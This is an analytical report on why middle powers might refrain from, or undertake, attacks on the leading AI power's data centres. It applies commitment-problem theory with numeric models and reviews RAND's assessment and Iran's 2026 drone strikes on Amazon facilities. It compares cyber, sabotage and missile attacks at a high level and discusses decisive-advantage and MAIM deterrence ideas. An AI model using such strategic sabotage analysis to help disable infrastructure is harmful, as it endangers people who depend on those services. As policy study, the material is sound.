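# Why middle powers cooperate with a leading AI power instead of attacking its data centres

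## The bargain and its parties

A handful of companies in the United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), with the Chinese companies some months behind. They train and run it in large data centres, which depend on machines, chips, money and land from many other countries. Some of those countries could also damage the data centres. In May 2026 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies how the world might come through the arrival of very advanced AI, described a bargain that would give them a reason not to do so. The United States would build its most powerful AI to refuse to help crush other states. In return those states "cooperate economically, don't attack US data centres, and don't threaten nuclear war".

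In Davidson's optimistic case, the United States gives up little by promising not to take control of other countries. It can still grow as rich as it likes and keep itself safe, and Davidson thinks controlling other countries is not an important American goal anyway. In the pessimistic case, a truly binding promise would have to hold even if a later government tried to retrain the AI or switch it off, and Americans might find it insane to hand over that much control.

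The bargain has a chance because the United States needs help. Davidson thinks it is unclear whether the United States or China will be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, and middle powers can tip the contest. Davidson's essay advises them to be ready to sell their chips and chip-making equipment to China if the United States shuts them out of its AI, and at a late stage to demand kill switches on American data centres. The peace Davidson has in mind is therefore conditional, and middle powers would keep the means to end it.

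### Who leads, and by how much

The leading AI power ("the leader") is the state whose companies or agencies have the most capable AI systems and most of the computing power to run them. As of December 2026, this is the United States.

The evidence on computing power is clearer. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in its regularly updated *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has roughly 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but this is a crude measure because one site can have more capacity than hundreds of others combined.

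The US lead in capability is narrower and more disputed. Epoch AI also keeps an index of model capabilities, on which every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models followed after seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

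In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, the part of programming that deals with what users see on a screen. The headline overstates the result, because K3 trailed the best American models in cyberattack tests that the British and American government testers published a week later. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 was also tested on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and it never ran code of its own choosing on the target. The best American models did so on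 an average of 20 of the flaws. The tests were preliminary and covered only cyberattack, but in a contest between states that skill surely matters more than front-end coding. In October, Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, still described American companies as producing the most powerful models.

China is therefore second, months behind the leader. Some accounts rank the United States and China together, such as ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), which calls them "the two leading AI powers". Either way, China is too strong to count as a middle power. It matters to middle powers mostly as an outside option, meaning what they could get if they walked away from a deal. Davidson sees China as the only source of frontier AI for a country that has fallen out with Washington.

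Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, so a model can be at the frontier in spring and behind it by winter. Lawmakers need a fixed threshold, and California's Senate Bill 53 treats a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A model can meet one definition without meeting the other. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship in August 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold. Epoch AI marks this estimate as speculative.

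AI infrastructure consists of the data centres, chips, power supply and networks that companies use to train and run frontier AI. Most of the leader's infrastructure is on its own territory, but American firms also have AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, within reach of states that could not strike a data centre in Tennessee.

### The states in the middle

A middle power is a state that does not build the most capable AI but has enough industry, money, diplomatic weight or arms to affect those that do. International-relations scholars have not agreed on a definition of the term. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction where no frontier developer has its headquarters, but whose market, regional influence or rules give it some leverage over how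 companies deploy their models. It uses the 10²⁶ compute threshold to identify frontier developers. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train their own general-purpose models, but both companies fall below the threshold on estimated computing power.

Britain is hard to classify for a different reason, but it belongs among the middle powers. Epoch AI's table credits the Gemini models of Google DeepMind, a laboratory that began in London, to both the United States and the United Kingdom. But Google has owned the laboratory since 2014, and it's hard to see a British government deciding who may use Gemini against Washington's wishes.

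Davidson has in mind a shorter list, limited to liberal democracies with some influence over AI: Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. All of them are friendly to the United States. If middle powers are defined by military strength as well as industry, they also include Iran, which has no part in the American supply chain and has already struck American data centres.

### Restraint and what resembles it

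Restraint is a middle power's decision not to attack the leader's AI infrastructure even though it could do some damage. An observer sees only that no attack happens, which can also have other causes.

Kenya, for instance, is drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers that Schwab and colleagues found anywhere in their sample. It has no missile or aircraft that could reach a data centre in Tennessee. That it has not attacked one reveals nothing about what it would like to do. (Inability comes in degrees, of course, since hacking takes less than a bomber fleet.)

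The Netherlands has modern armed forces and a great deal at stake, but it has very likely never considered attacking a leading AI power's data centres. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) is a fair guide to what such states do consider. Its four routes are to specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with other middle powers, or hedge by mixing suppliers. The Netherlands is its example of the first, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, which gives the Dutch government leverage. The paper does not include attack as a route, probably because these states do not consider it, though a think tank's paper is thin evidence of what defence ministries discuss in private.

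Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Banks, businesses and consumers in the region lost digital services. On 30 November, Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran could target US-linked data centres in the Middle East if Washington ordered new strikes on Iran (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). The condition implies that Iran might hold its fire if the United States does. Iran has no stake in American AI to lose, so if it does hold its fire, the most likely reason is fear of American bombs, though this is an inference from Iran's situation.

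These cases look alike as long as nobody attacks, but each would end under different conditions. Kenya's would end if it acquired the means to attack, and Iran's if it stopped believing the American threat or felt it had nothing left to lose. The Dutch case would end once someone in government seriously considered an attack. If the Netherlands then decided against it, that would be restraint in the strict sense. By this standard few of America's allies are showing restraint today, because they have not considered attacking.

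### Why the question could come up

Most middle powers are allies or partners of the leader, and there is no sign that any of them plans to attack it. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Japan, South Korea and the European Union are among the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, a US-led group launched in December 2025 to cooperate on AI supply chains. The question is what would keep allies peaceful while the gap in power grows, perhaps very fast. Their restraint would need little explanation if the balance were going to stay as it is.

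There are early signs of strain. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic temporarily cut off foreign access to its best models, and allied governments learned how little say they had. Anton Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* suggests that middle powers in a weak position in an AI-driven economy might be tempted to try to slow AI progress. Doing so through diplomacy or regulation would be far less drastic than attacking data centres, but it would mean that an ally had come to see the leader's AI as something to hold back. According to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with Leicht, as the owners of frontier AI pull ahead, the dominant power may also want a weaker country's land or a military base there, and a country without economic leverage could do very little about it.

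For now each side has things the other lacks. The leader supplies AI models, processors and cloud services, and gives its allies military protection. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the machines, optics, wafers and memory that go into making chips, and Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the leading AI chips. Gulf states such as the United Arab Emirates bring energy, capital and sites for data centres. Brookings treats this mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on all sides and warns middle powers against using it to apply pressure, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. Davidson wants them to use it while it lasts. They differ partly because Brookings is thinking of long development timelines and industrial policy, whereas Davidson expects the allies' contributions to lose value as American AI improves.

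Even Davidson sees a way the exchange might last. AI creates economic value only in combination with other things, such as factories, manual labour, expert know-how and trusted brands. The owners of those things, rather than the AI companies, might collect most of the gains, as has often happened with general-purpose technologies. If they do, and if most of those things are outside the United States, other countries will receive a good part of the gains and stay rich enough to matter for as long as they can buy access to the best models. Both conditions are plausible today. But Davidson's essay begins from the possibility that the United States ends up producing 99% of world output, and in that case most of those things would no longer be outside it.

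### Decisive strategic advantage

If the gap grows large enough, the leading state has what writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it can impose its will on all other states and keep doing so. A state that could win any one war would not have this advantage if its rivals would catch up within a few years.

Whether AI can give anyone such an advantage is disputed, starting with whether the technology will advance that far. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal reports that many leaders of frontier labs expect performance to keep rising predictably with more data and computing power. If they are right, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years and would transform geopolitics. Segal adds that it "is not a given". Other researchers are more sceptical, and unexpected bottlenecks could slow progress.

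If it does arrive, the leader might not have it alone for long. A lead of seven months is short for ordinary military technology, but it could be long if AI speeds up its own development, because much more would happen in those months. Winter-Levy argues that the outlook for middle powers depends on the speed of progress and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. The premium grows if laboratories learn to stop rivals from training weaker models on the outputs of stronger ones, and if the United States keeps its lead in chips. K3's strong showing in July suggests a small premium, but chip forecasts suggest a larger one. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

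The leader would still have to turn better AI into control over other states, some of which have nuclear weapons. Davidson advises middle powers that have them to keep a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. This advice makes sense only if the leader's AI could not find and disable those weapons first. In that case, the leader might dominate the world economy and still be unable to dictate to a nuclear-armed state such as France.

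Governments will have to act on their expectations before anyone can settle these points. If a middle power thinks a decisive advantage is impossible, it can assume that the leader will keep needing chips, sites and allies, and can treat the bargain as ordinary trade. If it thinks such an advantage is likely, it has to plan for a time when the leader no longer needs anything from it, and take into account Davidson's warning that its leverage shrinks the longer it waits.

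## Why a state attacks or refrains: preventive war and the commitment problem

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. A middle power would have this motive if it thought the leader was gaining a permanent advantage. Political scientists often explain such attacks with an argument that James Fearon and Robert Powell developed in two papers. They had armies and territory in mind, but the argument also applies to chips and data centres with very little change.

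### Why war is a puzzle

War harms both sides, whoever wins. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that two states would both be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever outcome the war would bring, because they would avoid the fighting. Since a deal that both prefer exists before the war starts, an explanation of war has to show why the two sides did not settle. It isn't enough to say that one side expected to gain more than it lost, or that there was no world government to stop it.

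*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) models this as a game in which one state makes an offer and the other accepts it or fights. In an invented example, North and South share land worth 100, of which North holds 40. North would have a 60% chance of winning a war for all of it, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of the land's value. War is then worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 to North and 0.4 × 80 = 32 to South. North is dissatisfied because 48 is more than the 40 it holds. But South can raise North's share to 48 and keep 52, which is 20 more than it would get from war. That 20 is the value the war would have destroyed. As long as South knows how strong North is, it does better to concede than to fight, however much it has to concede.

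Fearon finds two convincing reasons why real states miss such deals. One is that states know their own strength and resolve better than others do, and have an incentive to bluff. The other is that they may be unable to bind themselves to keep a deal. Fearon also considers disputes over indivisible things, but finds this explanation weaker. Powell argues that even in those disputes, both sides prefer some agreements to war, and the problem is again that neither can be sure the other will keep them.

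### How a shift in power breaks the deal

A commitment problem arises when two sides both want a deal, but it fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. No court can enforce a deal between states.

In the usual story of preventive war, a declining state attacks before its rival grows too strong. Fearon thinks this story doesn't explain why the rising state, which does not want a war while it is still weak, fails to avoid one by making concessions. It also doesn't explain why the declining state should fear a future attack, since the two could still strike deals later. The commitment problem explains both. The rising state cannot credibly promise to keep making concessions once it no longer needs to, and the declining state often has to fear the terms it will have to accept later rather than an attack.

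Suppose that the land yields 100 a year for ten years, and that whoever wins a war keeps what is left of it for the whole period. War now would be worth 480 to North and 320 to South. South would gladly promise North 48 a year, which would give North the same 480 and leave South with 520. But North's chance of winning is about to fall from 60% to 10%. From next year South can keep North from fighting with only 8 a year, and North can see that South will then give no more than that. Even if South hands over the whole 100 in the first year, North gets 172 in total, far less than the 480 it can expect from war. So North attacks, although if South could have been held to its promise, South would have been 200 better off and North no worse off.

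If North's chance of winning fell by just five percentage points a year, there would be no war. A war next year would still be worth 396 to North, and South could give North the missing 84 out of this year's 100, then do the same every year after that. Powell's condition therefore requires a shift in power that is both large and rapid, because the rising state can compensate its rival for a slow decline but not for a sudden one.

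Powell finds the same mechanism in disputes over things that give their holder power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Chip-making machines are somewhat similar, because each one that a middle power sells to the leader makes the leader a little stronger in the next negotiation.

It is uncertain whether AI will bring a large and rapid shift in power. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call such shifts in economic power "exceedingly rare". But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. If that majority is right, the rarity of past shifts is weak evidence about the effect of AI. Sceptics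 reply that even brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement and production.

### The middle power's choice

A small model, using only invented numbers, shows how these considerations fit together for a middle power that cooperates with the leader.

Cooperation pays the middle power an amount c each year, in trade, access to AI and protection. It values a payment next year at d times the same payment now, where d, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each year there is a chance h that the leader turns on its partner, after which the partner gets nothing. The value of cooperation, V, is therefore this year's payment plus, with chance 1 − h, the same prospect again a year later:

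V = c + d(1 − h)V, and so V = c / (1 − d(1 − h)).

An attack succeeds with probability p. Success is worth A to the attacker, but the attacker loses K, including losses from retaliation, whether or not the attack succeeds. The expected value of attacking is therefore pA − K.

If c = 1 and d = 0.95, cooperation with a perfectly reliable leader is worth 20. A 5% yearly chance of betrayal cuts this to about 10, and a 10% chance cuts it to about 7. If A = 15, K = 3 and p = 0.6, an attack is worth 6 and becomes the better choice once h, the yearly chance of betrayal, passes about 12%. If p is only 0.3, an attack is worth 1.5, and h has to pass about 65%. If p is below about 27%, cooperation is better however high h is, because even one more year of it is worth more than an attack.

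*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) derives a similar threshold for a state that decides only once. In its game, the leader may be benign today but turn aggressive by the time it has a decisive strategic advantage. The weaker state refrains only if the chance of this change is no greater than its loss from a war now divided by its loss if the leader used that advantage. If the second loss is ten times the first, the limit is 10%. War always removes the threat in this game, so the limit would be higher if the attack might fail.

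A government may put the chance of betrayal below both thresholds, even if they look alarmingly low. Patell and Guest list three things a rival may doubt: that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would want to use it to destroy other states' sovereignty. If a government gives the first an even chance, and each of the others an even chance provided those before it are true, the chance of all three is one in eight. Spread over ten years, that is a little over 1% a year. At that level, cooperation is worth about 16 in the example, compared with 6 for the attack.

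Three additions to the model move the threshold a good deal:

- **Being turned on may be much worse than getting nothing.** Suppose it costs the partner a further 10, and that a failed attack brings the same loss. With p = 0.6, the threshold then falls from about 12% to 8%. With p = 0.3, it falls from about 65% to 30%.
- **Safety can be expensive.** Powell describes a separate route to war, in which a state attacks because deterring its rival year after year would cost more than trying to remove the threat. If the partner spends 0.4 a year on protecting itself against the leader, cooperation pays only 0.6, and with p = 0.6 the threshold drops to about 5%.
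- **A successful attack may only buy time.** Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves a commitment problem unless it destroys one of the sides. No middle power could destroy the United States, which would rebuild its data centres and trust its partner less than before. If success is worth 8 instead of 15, the threshold rises from about 12% to 53%.

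The last point counts heavily for restraint, and how heavily depends on what an attack can achieve.

### The leader's choice

The middle power's estimate of h should depend on what the leader would gain and lose by breaking its word. Let b be what the middle power's cooperation is worth to the leader each year. If the leader breaks its word, it makes a one-off gain, perhaps by taking territory or dictating terms, but loses that cooperation from next year on, which is worth b × d/(1 − d). The leader keeps its word as long as the gain is smaller than this loss.

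With d = 0.95, the lost cooperation is worth 19 times b. If b = 1, the leader resists any gain below 19. If b falls tenfold to 0.1, the limit falls to 1.9, and a gain of 5, which the leader would have resisted before, is now worth taking. This could happen without the leader becoming more aggressive or less patient, perhaps because its AI has learned to design the machines it used to buy from its partner. Davidson expects roughly this to happen to the allies' contributions.

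Greater patience could make up for some of this, but the leader would need a discount factor above 0.98 to resist a gain of 5 when b is 0.1. The gain may also grow as b falls. Patell and Guest call this the "power shift problem", in which sums that look very large today could seem trivial to a state that AI has made far richer. In their analysis, a promise restrains an aggressive government only if the government would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominance. These losses include trade, and the leader could add others, for example by putting technical limits on its own AI.

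A partner's safety also depends on how the leader's other partners would respond to an attack on it. Suppose that ten middle powers, each worth 0.1 a year to the leader, would all stop cooperating if it turned on any one of them. The leader would again be risking 19. A partner that has become nearly useless on its own can therefore be fairly safe in a group, provided that the others really would stop cooperating.

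A middle power that knew all these quantities for the current American government still could not know them for a later one. Patell and Guest's "type shift problem" is that the people in charge change, and so do the aims of those who stay. They suggest that rivals may expect the worst because nobody in government has held power on such a scale. The chance h covers all of this, including a fall in b, a larger prize and a different president.

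Even a middle power that is certain the leader will turn on it in ten years has no reason to attack today if it can attack just as well next year, because waiting brings another year's benefits. It would wait until shortly before the break, and attack earlier only if its chance of success, p, were falling fast enough. In the example, p has to fall from 0.6 to below about 0.55 within a year. A leader that starts protecting its data centres therefore gives a partner that already expects betrayal a reason to attack before the work is finished, even though good protection makes an attack less attractive afterwards.

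### RAND's estimate of the danger

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of the American research institute RAND apply the theory of preventive war to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their framework's four variables from the paper's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

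The first variable is the size, speed and duration of the expected shift in power. In the model, a large shift raises the leader's gain from betrayal and lowers b, while a fast one leaves the partner no time to adjust. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, as most technologies have, a state that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to attack.

The second variable is the effectiveness of an attack. It corresponds to p, and also to A, because destroying a data centre achieves little if the work moves elsewhere. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. The third variable, K, is what the attacker would lose by attacking, and its largest component is the risk of escalation to general war.

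The last variable, how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, is the same variable as h. Burdette and Demelash define conflict to include excessive coercive demands as well as armed conflict, so a government could think an American invasion absurd and still expect conflict with the leader.

They think an attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. A government must also think that force would work and that it could avoid a catastrophic war. Preventive attacks should be rare if they require so many conditions, but this reason is weaker than it seems because the beliefs tend to occur together. A president who is convinced that superintelligence is near probably also thinks that it will change everything quickly and permanently.

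Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a state would attack. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop a rival's programme, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity. But they add that a government might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, as the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Policymakers would by then no longer dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

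Other writers are more worried. Patell and Guest describe a wide range of estimates, with Burdette and co-authors at the low end and Dan Hendrycks and co-authors at the high end. Hendrycks and co-authors want states to threaten sabotage to deter each other from seeking AI dominance. A LessWrong essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, attributes a significant risk of pre-emptive war to Fearon's two mechanisms, mainly the commitment problem. The low estimate is more convincing on present evidence, at least for middle powers. They have fewer ways to hurt the leader than China has, and most depend on the leader for their defence, which makes K very large.

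Middle powers with nuclear weapons may have less reason to attack. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI will give no state a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, France would have to distrust the leader more than South Korea would before it had a reason to attack, because France's nuclear weapons limit the harm the leader could do to it.

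Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and may be able to use it in the attack, which would raise p and lower K. It would also be defending an advantage it already has. A middle power close to building its own frontier AI might therefore have more to fear from the leader than the leader has to fear from it.

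### Mistaken beliefs

The model uses the true values of h and p, but governments act on their estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose the real chance of betrayal is 5% a year, so that cooperation is worth about 10. A government that believes the chance is 15% values cooperation at about 5, and attacks because it expects an attack to be worth 6. If it has also overestimated its chance of success, and p is really 0.3, the attack is worth only 1.5.

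Such errors are easy to make about AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, that tests of its abilities are imprecise, and that a secret cyberattack may have weakened one side without its knowledge. Both sides could therefore enter a war expecting to win. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that fear of a disarming first strike could provoke an attack even if no such strike is technically possible.

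Some errors, though, make war less likely. A government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will set h too low and go on cooperating. Uncertainty may make the pressure to act especially strong, but it may also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear, according to *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, RAND's Spanish-language notice of one of its papers on preventive action.

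Better information is therefore only a partial remedy. Powell's example is Britain in the late 1930s. At first Britain and France were unsure what Hitler wanted, and made concession after concession. As they learned more, war became more likely, because Britain grew confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. Similarly, even perfect knowledge of the leader's plans would not reassure a middle power if those plans threatened it.

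### Who decides and who pays

The model treats each state as a single person who enjoys the gains and bears the losses. Fearon makes the same simplification, but admits in a footnote that it leaves out the important possibility that leaders benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. If a ruler feels only a third of the losses from an attack, K falls from 3 to 1 in the example, the attack is worth 8, and the threshold drops from about 12% to 8%.

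The gains from cooperation are also spread unevenly. If they go mostly to one chip company and its shareholders, a government that depends on other voters may value c at much less than the country as a whole receives. But a company with a lot to lose may lobby harder for peace than millions of people who would each lose a little. Domestic politics can therefore raise or lower the threshold, depending on the country.

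Powell also describes wars that would not happen if states were single actors. Factions within a country cannot commit to sharing power or wealth, and fighting results when the balance between them shifts. AI could cause such shifts inside a middle power, for instance by enriching data centre owners at the expense of office workers. A promise from the leading AI power would not help prevent that kind of conflict.

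### Waiting for someone else to attack

If many middle powers fear the leader, an attack by any one of them could benefit them all, but the attacker alone would face retaliation. Each would therefore like another to go first, which economists call free-riding.

If h is 20% in the original example with p = 0.6, cooperation is worth about 4 and an attack is worth 6, so a middle power on its own would attack. But a bystander gets the expected benefit of another state's attack, 0.6 × 15 = 9, without incurring K. A middle power therefore does better to wait if it thinks there is more than about a 13% chance that another state will attack this year.

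An attack becomes less likely as more states share the same motive. A lone state attacks at once. With two identical states that cannot coordinate, each has about a 13% chance of attacking in a given year, so the chance that at least one attacks is about 24%. With ten states, that chance falls to about 14%. These numbers assume that each state correctly guesses how likely the others are to act, which would be hard for real governments.

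*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes a related problem in which each state building AI has an incentive to speed up, although all might be safer if they slowed down together. Pursuing separate interests makes the world more dangerous in that case, but it makes would-be attackers less likely to attack the leader. A leader that wanted to be safe might prefer ten mildly resentful partners to one desperate one.

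Free-riding protects the leader less if discontented states form a coalition and share the burden of an attack. It also does little to stop a state with its own quarrel with the leader. Iran struck the Amazon data centres for its own reasons, so it had no reason to wait for another state to do it. Most bystanders would lose from an attack that cut off their access to American AI, so they have reason to talk the attacker out of it.

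The same temptation weakens the middle powers' joint threat to stop cooperating with the leader if it betrays one of them. Each would want the others to give up their trade with the leader while it kept its own. If the leader expects most of them to keep trading, it has little to fear from betraying a single partner whose cooperation it no longer needs.

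## What an attack on AI infrastructure can achieve

In the model, p is the chance that an attack succeeds. Success means delaying the leader's AI long enough to change how the leader can later treat the middle power, which gains nothing from a shorter delay. An attack may damage a data centre without causing that much delay.

### Forms of attack

In a covert cyber operation, attackers break into computers to steal a model, spoil a training run or shut equipment down. In covert sabotage, people do physical damage while hiding which government they work for. An open strike uses missiles or drones, and everyone soon knows who sent them. The comparison below is a rough judgement, because only open strikes have left much public evidence.

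| | Covert cyber operation | Covert sabotage | Open strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Lost work, some broken equipment | Part of one site, or its power supply | Whole buildings and the people in them |
| Delay | Days to months | Weeks to months | Months or years for the site, much less for the leader |
| Deniability | High at first | Moderate | Almost none |
| Likely retaliation | Hacking in return, sanctions | Sanctions, perhaps force | Military force |

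Retaliation is hard to predict. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that under the American nuclear policy review of 2018, the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Data centres also serve far more than AI research. American agencies and armed forces increasingly rely on AI systems, and American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that interruptions at the data centres running them could put vital national functions at risk. Washington might therefore see an attack meant only to slow down a laboratory as an attack on the whole country.

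Stealing a model would narrow the gap with the leader without slowing the leader down. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A middle power would gain less from a stolen model because it has far fewer chips to run it on. Delaney raises the same doubt about how much even China would gain in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

Governments can also try to slow a rival's AI by influencing its public debate. OpenAI reported that operators working for Beijing ran covert campaigns to sway the American debate on AI and technology policy, according to *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank. If such a campaign persuaded Americans to block data centres in their own country, it would slow American AI more than most missile strikes could, at much less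 risk.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

The best evidence on open strikes comes from the Gulf. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. At about 4:30 pm local time the next day, something hit an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in the United Arab Emirates. According to 404 Media, Amazon at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire, and that the fire department had cut the power.

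A day and a half later, Amazon said drones were the cause. Its notice, reproduced in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026), described direct hits on the two facilities in the Emirates and a strike close to the one in Bahrain. Amazon's wording suggests a drone narrowly missed the Bahrain facility, and The Stack dates the outage there to Monday 2 March, though some accounts attribute the damage to debris or date it to 1 March.

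AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres kept apart so that if one zone fails, the others can keep running. In the Emirates, the strikes badly impaired two of the three zones. The blasts damaged the buildings and their power supply, and the water used to put out the fires caused more damage. *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones* (heise) counts 25 interrupted services and 34 more with problems. Government bodies were among the customers affected, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

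The outages lasted much longer than the fires. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers had moved elsewhere by then, many with the help of backups. Amazon was still repairing the other two Emirati zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

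In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). In a September notice, Amazon attributed the Bahrain losses to damage across several zones, but the events of March and April could have caused that damage without a July strike. Amazon's Bahrain facilities had also been offline since April, so even a direct hit in July would have destroyed a site no longer serving customers.

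Iran's stated reasons concerned the war, not AI. It presented the March attacks as retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign. *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed* (Williams, 2026) describes the July strike as a response to American attacks on civilian infrastructure at Darkhovin.

The strikes may have harmed planned data centres more than existing ones. The Emirates plan a complex that would draw five gigawatts of power, and officials had boasted that OpenAI would be its first tenant. In September OpenAI had still not signed a lease, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The drones may not be the reason, but any company considering spending tens of billions of dollars in the Gulf now has to take them into account. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the Emirates are considering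 underground data centres.

A few drones, each a tiny fraction of the cost of a data centre, put large sites out of action for more than six months. They also defeated a design meant to survive the loss of any one zone. This is strong evidence that a determined state can cheaply do expensive damage to data centres within its reach.

The Iranian case is much weaker evidence about what a partner of the United States would do. Iran was already at war, so the United States was bombing it whether or not it hit Amazon, and it had no trade with the United States worth protecting. In the model's terms, both c, the yearly value of cooperation, and the extra loss from this attack were close to zero. The strikes also did not slow frontier AI development. The sites were ordinary cloud facilities serving the region, there is no sign that anyone trained frontier models in them, and American laboratories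 continued their work in the United States.

### From damage to delay

To slow frontier AI development, an attacker would have to destroy computing power faster than the leader could replace it. Suppose the leader's stock of AI chips doubles in computing power every year, and new chips keep arriving on schedule. If an attack destroyed half the stock, the leader would regain its old level in seven months. If it destroyed nine-tenths, recovery would take about 11 months. Three years after either attack, the leader would be less than two months behind where it would otherwise have been, because most of its chips would have been added since the attack.

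These calculations are optimistic for the leader, because it would need new buildings as well as new chips, and investors might refuse to pay for a building that an enemy was likely to hit. But the leader could also move computing power from ordinary customers to its best laboratory. An attacker that wanted a lasting delay would have to strike repeatedly or cut off the supply of chips. Some middle powers could cut off that supply without using force, by refusing to sell.

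Even a delay of a few months might be worth having, but China is only months behind the United States, so an attack that delayed the United States by that long might give China the lead. China would benefit, but a middle power such as South Korea would have replaced a leader that defends it with one that does not, and would have made an enemy of its protector. It could avoid this only by delaying both countries at once, which is far beyond its means. For most American allies, A, the value of a successful attack, is therefore small even if p is high.

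### The MAIM argument

The best-known argument about sabotage concerns superpowers. In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike. Together with a later defence by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, the argument runs as follows:

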